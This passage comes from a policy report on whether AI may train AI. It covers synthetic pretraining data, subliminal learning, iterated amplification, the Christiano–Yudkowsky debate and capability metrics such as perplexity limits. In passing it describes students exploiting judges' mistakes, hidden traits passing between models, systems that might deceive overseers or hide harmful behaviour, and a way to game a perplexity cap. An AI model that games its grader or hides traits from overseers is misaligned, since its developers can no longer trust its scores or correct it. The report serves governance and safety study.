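The student could also surpass its teacher at grading, as Yuan and colleagues' model did in each round, though by less than 2 points. A better grader may be more useful for training the next model than a better writer. But *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce better students, and linked the student's progress to how much the scores vary. For example, a judge that ranks every reply correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.51 gives the student little to learn from.

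A judge reaches its limit when it can no longer tell better work from worse. A student can surpass its judge's ability long before it reaches that limit. Past the limit, a rising score may mean only that the student has become better at exploiting the judge's mistakes, as happened with GPT-4o-mini. When *J-Zero* kept its judge fixed, the student stopped improving after about three rounds, but when the judge trained too, the student improved through all ten and finished 4.4 points higher on open-ended tasks.

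In some methods, it is hard to say which model is the teacher. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers without giving the right answer, a preference or a verdict. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the comments, and the strong model learns to answer as that copy does without seeing the comments. The teacher could be the weak critic, which was less capable than the student from the start, or the frozen copy, which is a version of the student that has read the comments.

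## How much of a new model's training already comes from earlier models?

Teachers are even harder to identify in pre-training, because several earlier models may help prepare the text. Developers that publish details now routinely use earlier models to choose web pages. In one recent case, earlier models also wrote nearly half of the training text.

### From web page to training text

Pre-training text usually starts as a crawl, a copy of billions of web pages collected by software. The table shows how a typical pipeline processes this text.

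| Step | What a model may do | Who wrote the resulting words |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | Read scanned pages and correct errors | People |
| Remove duplicates and junk | Usually nothing, since simple rules are enough | People |
| Keep the best pages | Grade a sample, which a small classifier learns to imitate | People |
| Rewrite pages | Turn a page into clearer prose or into questions and answers | A model, using facts from the page |
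| Write new text | Invent textbooks, problems and solutions | A model |
| Choose the mix | Serve as a small-scale trial of each possible mix | No change |

Even the first step can add a lot of text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used one Qwen2.5 model to extract text from PDF-like documents and another to clean it up. This produced trillions of extra tokens.

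### Filtering

A large model is too slow to grade billions of pages, so developers have it grade a sample and train a much smaller model to copy its grades. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gave Llama 2's chat model its quality requirements for Llama 3's training data and had it decide whether sample pages met them. Meta then trained a small classifier on those decisions and used it to score every page. It also used Llama 2's labels to train classifiers that look for code and mathematical reasoning.

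*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) measured how much this kind of filtering helps. Llama 3 70B graded 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a classifier trained on most of those grades then scored a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens. The researchers trained two models with 1.7 billion weights on the same amount of text, one on 350 billion tokens from the full collection and the other on 350 billion from the filtered pages. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

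Filtering also passes the grader's biases on to the new model. The researchers prompted Llama 3 to focus on primary and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour very technical pages. The filtered collection contains more material about education and history and less about business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia and academic text but worse at predicting Reddit posts.

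The choice of grader matters too. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian company Yandex describes two classifiers trained on a large model's labels, one with 0.5 billion weights and one with 8 billion. The smaller one had rejected pages that the larger one rated highly, and adding those pages to the training text gave the most consistent gains. Running the larger classifier on every page would have taken more than 200,000 hours of chip time, so Yandex first used filters that needed less computing and ran it on only about 5% of the pages.

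### Rewriting

Rewriting presents the same facts in several forms. If a page states that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703, a model might turn this into a tour guide's speech or a question about which century the city was founded in. Yandex notes that the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, also vary the wording of text instead of repeating it.

Yandex tested this on encyclopedia pages that it knew contained the answers to a set of factual questions. It briefly continued training an existing model on different versions of those pages.

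| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5 |
| Questions and answers only | 59.6 |
| Rewritten pages only | 61.8 |
| Original pages, plus questions and answers | 62.7 |
| Original pages, plus rewritten pages | 64.1 |
| All three | 66.4 |

The source pages were the same throughout, so most of the 6.9-point gain probably came from presenting the facts differently. At first, the benefit did not carry over to much longer training runs. Yandex thinks each useful fact had become too rare in the larger corpus. The company then rewrote about 30% of a much broader collection of factual pages, which added about 3 points on a harder test in a short training run.

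The model that does the rewriting does not need to be very capable. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study by the data company DatologyAI, found that the benefits of using a larger rewriting model level off beyond a moderate size. *Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, by Morcos, reports that rewritten text improved when the rewriting model grew from 1 billion to 3 billion weights, but that the gains began to level off at 8 billion. A model's general quality also did not predict the quality of the text it rewrote. Morcos has an interest in the method, because he is DatologyAI's chief executive and was writing for one of its investors. If he is right, a small old model can help train a much larger new one.

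Developers already use models to rewrite text on a very large scale. For Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion weights, DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The full training mix had 20 trillion tokens, of which the model trained on 17 trillion. If the mix included all the generated text, models wrote about 40% of it. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared different instructions, rewriting models and source pages, then used the best combination to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens.

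### Writing new text

Microsoft's phi models were an early test of training mainly on new text written by models. *It's All Training* (2026) recounts that Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion weights, learned mostly from synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. But using a single textbook format risked making the text too uniform, and later phi models brought back selected web pages.

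*It's All Training* goes further and trains a 600-million-weight model only on synthetic text. Other models wrote this text, almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Two identical models were trained for comparison, one on Wikipedia pages and the other on educational PDFs. Even after these two received some extra training on conversations and test questions, the model trained on synthetic text led them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones.

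This overstates what synthetic text adds by itself. The models that wrote the text had learned from a frontier model's answers, so the student indirectly benefited from a much stronger teacher. The student was also very small and did poorly on tests that require broad knowledge of the web.

The same practice occurs within the Qwen family of models. General, maths and programming versions of Qwen2.5 generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions, instructions and code for Qwen3's 36-trillion-token corpus. The maths version's training data also included text generated by its predecessor.

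*K2-Horizon* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives the most detailed public account, covering six open models. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to write 800 billion tokens of solutions to about 250 million maths problems, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write another 424 billion. GPT-OSS then turned Qwen3's solutions into study guides and dialogues, adding about 2.1 trillion tokens. It also generated 259 million programming tasks and wrote more than 3 trillion tokens of other material, such as lesson plans and legal memos, based on pages from the team's own collection.

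The team did not check most of this text for accuracy, so an exemption for training with an outside check would not cover most of it. The team argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that an error such as "2 + 2 = 5" is one wrong label among many right ones.

The team counts about 10 trillion of the corpus's 22 trillion tokens, or 45%, as synthetic. The true share is probably higher, because reasoning, instruction and similar data already make up 45% of the mix on which the team based its final recipe, while rewritten web pages count as web text. About three quarters of the text the team kept from two public web datasets is synthetic.

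More synthetic text is not always better. In a trial with 1.5 billion weights, a mix with 62% of its text in those mostly synthetic categories averaged 40.5 on 13 tests, compared with 36.6 for the 45% mix. But when the team used many small models to predict results at 31 billion weights, the order reversed, with 55.1 for the 62% mix and 57.4 for the 45% mix. The team followed the prediction and did not train a large model on the 62% mix, so the reversal remains untested. Still, it is a reason not to assume that much bigger models would show the large gains in *It's All Training*.

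Other developers report similar practices. The Korean company SK Telecom used text from stronger open models as well as its own, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages among the model's training data.

No experiment compares filtering, rewriting and new writing under the same conditions. All three have produced gains of several points, but these were measured with different models and tests, so the methods cannot be ranked.

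### What developers don't disclose

For the leading closed models, outsiders cannot tell how much of the training text earlier models wrote. *It's All Training* reports that many frontier labs use their best models to create internal training data, but that none of these datasets are public. Morcos notes that others have cited synthetic data as a key innovation behind GPT-5, but he gives no amounts.

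Developers of open models also leave out details. The Qwen team reports the amount of its synthetic text only as "trillions" of tokens, and Sirovatka and colleagues do not name the models that wrote Trinity Large's 8 trillion synthetic tokens. A rule limiting the share of model-written text would first have to require developers to keep and disclose better records.

### Accidental teachers

People post so much output from earlier models online that a developer can also train on it without meaning to, as DeepSeek may have done with R1's base model. Using only pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would avoid most such text, but it would leave the new model with little information about the years since.

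Quality filters could make this more common. A separate model rated the synthetic text from *It's All Training* much higher for reasoning and educational value than several public collections. The text was designed to be educational, so the ratings may be fair. But the judges in *CHIMERA* also preferred model-written maths problems to ones that experts had compiled. If graders generally favour model-written text, a filter meant to find the best human-written pages will keep a disproportionate number of AI-written ones.

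Some inherited habits are easy to spot. GPT-OSS ended 73% of its programming tasks for K2-Horizon with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji, and the team deleted these endings. Yandex found a less obvious problem in synthetic data, where answers about people's ages always included a birth date. A model trained on these answers may give a birth year when someone asks for an age.

Other traits may pass on with no visible sign in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model to be obsessed with a particular animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes came to favour the same animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers also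 found it in small Qwen and Gemma models.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same weights, or nearly the same. To see why, suppose a model has only two weights, and its output on a number prompt is the first weight plus twice the second. The second weight also controls how much the model likes cats. Training the teacher to like cats raises its weights by 0.1 and 0.3, so its output on the number prompt rises by 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.7. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains to match that output. Because the second weight has twice as much effect on the output, training raises it twice as much as the first, so the student comes to like cats too.

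For one small training step from a shared starting point, the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is proportional to the square of the shift in output. Here that square is 0.7², or 0.49. A square cannot be negative, so such a step never moves the student away from the teacher overall. If the student starts from different weights, the same output can depend on them differently, so this is no longer guaranteed.

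*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If so, ordinary pre-training, which changes all the weights, may not produce the effect. The researchers studied only open models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is unclear whether their explanation covers the GPT results.

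Pre-training usually starts from random weights, so a new model rarely shares a starting point with the models that generated its training text. The risk of picking up hidden traits from that text seems greater when developers build directly on existing weights. Yandex's previous model, for example, began as a copy of a Qwen3 model. Such a model could pick up these traits from text generated by other models built on the same weights, and checking the text would not reveal them.

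### What would a workable ban leave out?

A literal ban on AI improving AI would cover nearly every current language model. Even a developer that generated no training text and filtered web pages with simple rules would probably train on some pages written by AI. A workable ban would need a starting date, a threshold or an exemption.

A ban could allow training with any teacher released before its starting date. Such a ban would hardly have affected K2-Horizon's pre-training, because the models that wrote most of its synthetic text were more than a year old. If small models are good enough at rewriting, developers could keep using old ones for a long time. The date would matter more in later training. There, the K2-Horizon team used the newly released Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write tasks and demonstrations, and it reports that this improved its model. The waiting period in California's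 proposed bill would work much like a starting date that keeps moving forward.

A threshold could limit the share of training text that models write. But a developer with 1 trillion synthetic tokens could keep them all and still reduce their share from 25% to 10% by expanding the corpus from 4 trillion tokens to 10 trillion. A limit on the number of synthetic tokens would avoid this, but it would still count tokens from a lightly edited web page the same as tokens from a new solution to a hard problem.

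An exemption for filtering would be the easiest to define, because a filter adds no words of its own. It would still permit some improvement, as the 11-point gain on ARC shows. Rewriting is harder to exempt because the original text may also come from a model. For K2-Horizon, GPT-OSS rewrote solutions that Qwen3 had written. An exemption for rewriting would cover such text unless it required a human-written source.

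None of these options settles which model counts as the teacher. Llama 2 helped choose the web pages for Llama 3, Llama 3 graded pages for the FineWeb classifier, and that classifier helped grade the web pages for K2-Horizon. Other text in K2-Horizon's corpus came from Qwen3, which had learned from Qwen2.5. GPT-OSS wrote most of the synthetic text, but its own teachers can't be traced because OpenAI has not published the model's training data.

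K2-Horizon's teacher could be GPT-OSS, which wrote the most, or the most capable contributor, perhaps Kimi K3, or the team's own previous model, K2-V2. K2-V2 would be an odd choice, since much of what it passed on was a set of conversations in which GPT-OSS had written most of the answers. Whichever model is chosen, the surpassing test could give different results for students trained on the same text. Four K2-Horizon models, with between 3.7 billion and 36 billion weights, learned from one corpus, and the largest could surpass a teacher that the smallest does not.

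## Would a ban on AI-trained AI forbid a method of building safe AI?

A ban on models training models would also restrict some research meant to make AI safer. The clearest example is iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification, which uses a training loop much like AlphaZero's but includes a person. Paul Christiano developed it, partly while at OpenAI, to train models for work that people can neither do nor judge. Each model in the series is supposed to be better than the last, so the method can work only by doing what the surpassing test would forbid.

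### A person and many copies

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from tasks that have no answer key and are too big for a human rater to judge, such as designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in everything relevant at once, and a design's results could take ten years to appear.

Their solution is to let a person split the question up and give the parts to copies of the model in training. To compare two transit designs, the person might ask one copy which would cost more to maintain, another which passengers each would serve badly, and a third what could go wrong. The person then weighs the replies, which takes value judgments as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues write this combination as Amplify^H(X), where H is the human and X is the model. Training has four parts, which run at the same time:

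1. The person answers a question by putting subquestions to copies of X and combining the replies.
2. The developer trains a second model, H′, to imitate the person's choice of subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes the person's place and works with copies of X to answer many more questions.
4. The developer trains X to give those answers directly, without any subquestions.

The last part is the distillation, and the improved X then helps with harder questions.

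For example, in one of their test problems, eight numbered lockers each contain a slip with the number of another locker. The slip in locker 1 has the number 4, the one in 4 has 6, the one in 6 has 2, and the one in 2 has 7. The question is which locker you reach from locker 1 after following four slips. The model can see every slip, but the person gets only two queries per question, each of which can either look up one slip or ask a copy of the model.

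In round 1, the person splits the four-slip question into two two-slip questions. The untrained model's guesses are useless, so the person answers each question by looking up two slips. Two slips from locker 1 lead to locker 6, and two slips from locker 6 lead to locker 7. The developer trains the model on many such answers until it can answer two-slip questions directly.

In round 2, the person asks one copy where two slips lead from locker 1 and gets 6, then asks another where two slips lead from locker 6 and gets 7. So the answer to the original question is 7, which neither the person nor the model could have worked out alone. After training on such answers, the new model answers four-slip questions immediately, and the person can use it for eight-slip questions in round 3. The questions double in length each round, but the person only ever has to combine two replies.

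After ten rounds, one answer would replace 1,024 separate lookups. If all goes well, the final model approximates the conclusions that an enormous team of copies of the person would reach. It may reach them in a different way, because training teaches it the answers and not the steps.

In AlphaZero's training, the rules of the game determined who won. Iterated amplification has no such outside check, because its only standard is how the person splits questions and combines replies. An exemption for training with an outside check would not cover it.

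### What has to be true

The method assumes that a person working with several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues note that even if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

The method also assumes that imitation preserves good intentions as well as good answers. The first model learns from a person the developers trust, and each later model learns from that person working with the model before it. If every round preserves the person's intentions, the last model has them too, but one failure could affect every model that follows.

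Finally, small errors must not build up. Suppose each new model reproduces 99% of the combination's correct answers, and every question depends on two correct replies from the previous model. Accuracy is 99% after one round, 97% after two, 93% after three and 73% after five. If each model instead reproduces 99.9%, accuracy after five rounds is 97%.

Splitting a question well can catch some errors. Another of the 2018 problems was to find the shortest route through a network. To choose the first step, the method considered two candidates, at least one of which came from the model. It checked that each was next to the starting point, then used the model to estimate how far each was from the destination and took the closer one. A bad suggestion therefore often did no harm. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with a more general safeguard, in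 which the person and the copies also inspect the model whenever it changes.

### Experiments since 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle, including the locker problem with up to 64 lockers and 63 slips. A hand-written program split the questions in place of the person.

The models learned all five tasks almost as quickly as models trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice as much computing per question. The researchers ran the splitting program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of examples. If the same holds for real tasks, showing a model how to break problems up would take far less human work than solving the problems for it.

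But the researchers acknowledge that results on the puzzles don't show whether people can split up real problems. The puzzles also could not test whether good intentions survive, because the program that replaced the person had none. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said they had explored the method only in a preliminary way.

Later work came closer to real tasks but tested only parts of the method. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise short passages of a book and then to summarise the summaries. They called this a specific case of iterated amplification, but they had decided in advance how to divide the book.

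In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people improved the way a task was split by finding and fixing the steps that went wrong. On a sample of questions about scientific papers, the best version got 69% right, compared with 55% and 38% for two simpler ones. The gain from 55% to 69% seems to have come mostly from adding worked examples to the prompt, so it is weak evidence that splitting tasks helps. The paper also describes nearly all the splits tried until then as fairly simple, even those that used hundreds of model calls.

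Other developers have used the loop mainly to make models more capable. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models with 3 to 70 billion weights, trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". The model first uses extra computing on a problem, for example by reasoning at length or sampling several answers, then learns to produce the better result directly. The company calls this an alignment strategy, meaning a way to make AI do what people intend. But the steps it describes don't involve people, and it reports only scores on capability tests.

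Deep Cogito reported that its largest model at the time beat a Llama model of the same size, which Meta had distilled from a model with 405 billion weights. Three months later, *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion weights. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the loop, because the rival models differed in many other ways.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a leading lab using methods like Christiano's to oversee its models in production. The experiments above offer some evidence that the loop can raise a model's ability, but almost none about whether it keeps the model's intentions good.

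### Yudkowsky's objections

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said he admired the idea but could not see any version of it that would work.

He argued that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. Thousands of kind people could pass notes according to fixed rules and so run a computer program that none of them understands, and their kindness would have no influence on what the program does. Christiano agreed. He thought the danger comes from particular processes that search for ways to reach a goal nobody intended, and that the task is to combine the copies without creating such a process.

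Yudkowsky also doubted that hard ideas can be split up. He imagined a long series of workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He thought the only way they could invent an advanced method that depends on calculus was by blindly carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far thinking can be divided, and hoped to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

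Another objection was that imitation is harder than it sounds. People are far cleverer than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pen and paper, so an AI might need to be dangerously capable to imitate a person perfectly. An imperfect imitation could hide harmful behaviour. For example, it might write a program that solves Rubik's cubes as requested but also makes the computer transmit phone signals. It is easy to check that the program solves the cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else.

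Christiano did not expect perfect imitation either. The person and the copies together should be more capable than the new model, and he wanted them to examine its internal workings and look for situations in which it would behave badly. He wrote that he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed if either check proved impossible.

Yudkowsky understood one version to require training a million separate models and comparing their predictions to find the untrustworthy ones. Christiano agreed that a millionfold increase in cost would be unacceptable and thought even a tenfold increase would almost rule out that version, but he had already lost confidence in it. In another exchange, he said there was a more than one-in-three chance that alignment methods would keep working, without much extra effort, as AI grew more powerful. He took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that they would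 not.

The objection that the method takes too much computing now seems the weakest. Training in the 2018 experiments took only about twice the usual amount, although that figure does not include inspecting the models.

The objection about imitation is somewhat weaker now. Today's language models imitate people well enough to do useful work, and they usually give common-sense answers about what people should do. One participant in a later online discussion saw this progress as evidence that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic. Another replied that good behaviour in a model too weak to be dangerous is little reason to trust a stronger successor. Subliminal learning is a further worry, because research has found that hidden traits can pass between models with the same starting weights even when nothing in the training text looks wrong.

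It is still uncertain whether the overseers could find such faults, and this matters most because Christiano's answer to the imitation problem depends on it. It is also uncertain whether a group can understand a hard idea that none of its members understands. The fact that large jobs can be divided among workers does not show that it can.

### An earlier proposal

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested a different safety use of distillation three years earlier. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, considers what to do if AI systems can already make better AI systems but nobody understands how they work inside. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can describe a system. He proposes having such an AI rewrite itself to be as small as possible:

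Improve(initial AI, initial AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → distilled AI

The first term is the AI that does the rewriting, and the second is the AI it rewrites. The last term sets the goal, which is the most compact system that can still pass a range of learning tests. A system doesn't need vocabulary, history or detailed plans about the outside world to learn, and they take up space, so the rewriting should remove most of them. This is almost the reverse of ordinary distillation, because the new system keeps the ability to learn but loses most of the knowledge.

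People would then teach copies of this nearly empty learner a limited, audited set of facts. One copy might learn to design aircraft but nothing about language or politics. Resetting it after each task would stop it from accumulating other knowledge. Drexler acknowledges that these techniques cannot ensure safety on their own. It can be hard to predict what a very intelligent system will infer from a few facts, and several narrow systems could together have much broader abilities.

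### Would the surpassing test forbid these methods?

As with expert iteration, the answer depends on what counts as the teacher. If the teacher is the previous model, the locker model surpasses it in round 2, so a ban based on the surpassing test would forbid that round unless the training failed.

But if the teacher is the person working with the copies, no round of the 2018 experiments would count as AI improving AI, because the model was always less accurate than the combination it was learning to imitate.

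This second comparison can miss a lot of progress. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that each new version of AlphaGo Zero's network was better than the previous network alone, but not quite as good as the previous network with a search program. The network started with random moves. By the end, it had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional. With search, its rating was 5,185, far above that of any human player. A regulator who compared each network only with what it had learned from, the previous network with search, would have found no improvement in any round.

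Drexler's proposal fares better under the surpassing test. His distilled system is smaller than the original, knows less, and only has to pass the same learning tests, so it doesn't have to surpass the original at anything. But a ban on recursive self-improvement would probably forbid the project, because one AI rewrites another and the result must be able to improve AI systems.

Among other proposed bans, ControlAI's 2024 condition would cover iterated amplification, but the scientists' red line from Beijing might not, because a person approves and assists the process. In the 2018 design, however, H′ replaces the person for most of the work, and it is unclear whether the person's earlier choices would still count as assistance.

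A waiting period like the one in California's bill would slow fast, automated loops the most. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that AlphaGo Zero went through about 1,960 rounds. If each round had required a week's wait, training would have taken almost 38 years. A research project with five rounds would be delayed by only about a month.

### Should safety research be exempt?

The argument for an exemption is that a ban could block the research needed to lift it. Representative Khanna's planned ban, for example, would last until federal safeguards exist. Some of those safeguards may have to work on models whose answers people can't check, and researchers may need to train such models to find out which safeguards work. A ban could also block OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, because the student models nearly always outperform their teachers.

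The main objection is that the loop makes models more capable whatever its purpose, and Christiano's plan includes this gain in capability. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes the goal as assistants of unlimited power that only try to help the people they work for and can compete with less carefully built AI. If the method achieved that goal, it would raise capability about as well as the methods a ban is meant to stop.

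*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* argues that applying the loop to language models could rapidly increase their general ability, which would arguably be recursive self-improvement. It also warns that the gains might soon level off or that each round might take too long. Even so, a company could make a lot of progress before anyone outside knew.

A method's name can't determine whether it is exempt. Deep Cogito uses Christiano's term for a process that, as described, has no human overseer. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline in which a model learns from five million examples of a DeepSeek model completing tasks with software tools. This is mostly ordinary distillation from a larger model. A company's stated purpose is not a much better test, because almost any training that makes a model more reliable can be described as safety work. The technique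 behind Constitutional AI, for example, serves both reliability and safety.

An exemption could instead require a person to split the questions and judge the replies. It would not cover Deep Cogito's loop as the company describes it. Nor would it limit how capable the models became, since the person's role is to help them go beyond what people can do alone. Its drafters would also have to decide how much of the work a model trained to imitate that person could take over.

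A limit on capability seems more workable. Researchers could run the loop as long as every student stayed clearly less capable than the best models on sale, and they would have to report test results after each round. This would allow the 2018 puzzles and many experiments we would learn more from, such as having people split up real research questions or hiding a fault in a model to see whether the overseers find it.

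Whether such experiments would be enough depends on whether Christiano or Yudkowsky is right about the risks. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from smaller systems whose failures do no lasting harm. Yudkowsky was most worried about systems intelligent enough to deceive their overseers, and a method could pass every test on weaker models and still fail on those. The limit would still permit useful research at fairly low risk, but it would not really be a safety exemption, because a company that cared only about capability could also train models under it.

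## How could anyone tell that a student has surpassed its teacher?

Suppose a teacher model scores 90 in maths, 80 in programming and 40 in hacking, and its student scores 85, 82 and 60. If the three skills count equally, the student is better, with an average of about 76 to the teacher's 70. If maths has a weight of 0.6, programming 0.3 and hacking 0.1, the teacher is better, by 82 to 81.6. Both averages use the same results, so more testing would not settle which model is better until someone decides how much each skill counts.

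### Four meanings of "better"

A rule could count a student as better only if it beats its teacher at everything. That would permit the student in the example, which lost five points in maths. A company could always avoid such a rule by making its student worse than the teacher at something harmless, such as writing limericks.

A weighted average would forbid more, but it would let losses in one skill offset gains in another. With the weights that favour the teacher, the rule would still permit a student that scored almost 64 in hacking, 24 points more than its teacher.

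A rule could instead forbid any student that beats its teacher at a dangerous skill. It would forbid this student because of its hacking score, but permit one that was far better at maths and no better at hacking. Someone would have to list the dangerous skills. Programming would be hard to classify because it is useful to almost everyone and also central to AI research.

The last option is to compare what the two models can do for the same money. Suppose the student costs a fifth as much to run as the teacher, and it is obvious when a break-in has worked. The student then gets five attempts for the price of one by the teacher, which succeeds 40% of the time. If the attempts are independent, a student that succeeds in 60% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five 99% of the time, and even one that succeeds in only 20% would do so 67% of the time. This standard would therefore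 forbid a lot of compression distillation, whose purpose is to make models cheaper. It would permit a student that was slightly better than its teacher but ten times as expensive, although an attacker with enough money might not care about the expense.

### Combining many tests into one number

Two models have often taken different tests, which makes even a simple average hard to calculate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way around this, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that a model's score on a test follows this formula:

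score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ, also used in training reward models, turns α(C − D) into a number between 0 and 1. They estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On an imaginary test with D = 2 and α = 3, the formula predicts that GPT-5 would score 88% and GPT-4o 33%.

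The researchers started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and had a program search for the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that came closest to reproducing all the scores. If two models never took the same test, they can still be compared through other models that took both models' tests.

The index has no explicit weights, but the choice of tests has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two of similar difficulty practically doubles its influence. An index with six maths tests, three programming tests and one hacking test would tend to favour the teacher in the example. Ho and colleagues think their own collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. They acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test with images.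 The index leaves out price and speed, so it cannot show which model is better at equal cost.

Small differences on the index mean little. On the public scale, where GPT-5 scores 150, Epoch AI lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.07, with a likely range of 153.04 to 157.24, and GPT-5.3 Codex at 156.22, with a range of 153.70 to 159.65. These ranges overlap, so if one of the models had taught the other, the index could not clearly show which was better. Scores also change between publications. Gemini 3 Pro has 153.06 in that list and 153.99 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, probably because Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive. That change is almost as large as the gap between the two GPT models, so a law that used the index would have to specify a version.

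### Limits based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, so it needs no test questions. It uses the penalty from pre-training, −log p. Suppose a model gives the three tokens that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, which developers also call the loss. The perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, which means the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

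In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. Between GPT-4 and that model, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

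Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they meet a specific milestone for understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI gets, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

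The proposal is attractive for regulating models that train other models because a regulator would not need to know which model was the teacher, or whether there was one. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying the measure would work "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but had three objections to using it as a limit. The most important here is that it ignores reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), reported the comparisons Kaplan used. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5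 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. (Anthropic's index uses mostly internal tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes.)

Developers measure perplexity on the base model, which is a serious problem for using it to test whether a student has surpassed its teacher. Training on a judge's grades or AI preference labels happens later, as does most fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions, so the perplexity score would stay the same however much these methods improved the student. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little by this measure.

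Kaplan also objected that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because the penalty for a token with zero probability is infinite. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose one token in 100 contains a Z, and a developer trains its model to give each of those tokens a probability of one in ten million. The penalty for each is about 16, which raises the average loss by about 0.15, enough to make the loss of the model behind OpenAI's mathematical results similar to GPT-4's.

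Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice egregious cheating. But some cases would be unclear, such as a company training its models to predict several tokens at once.

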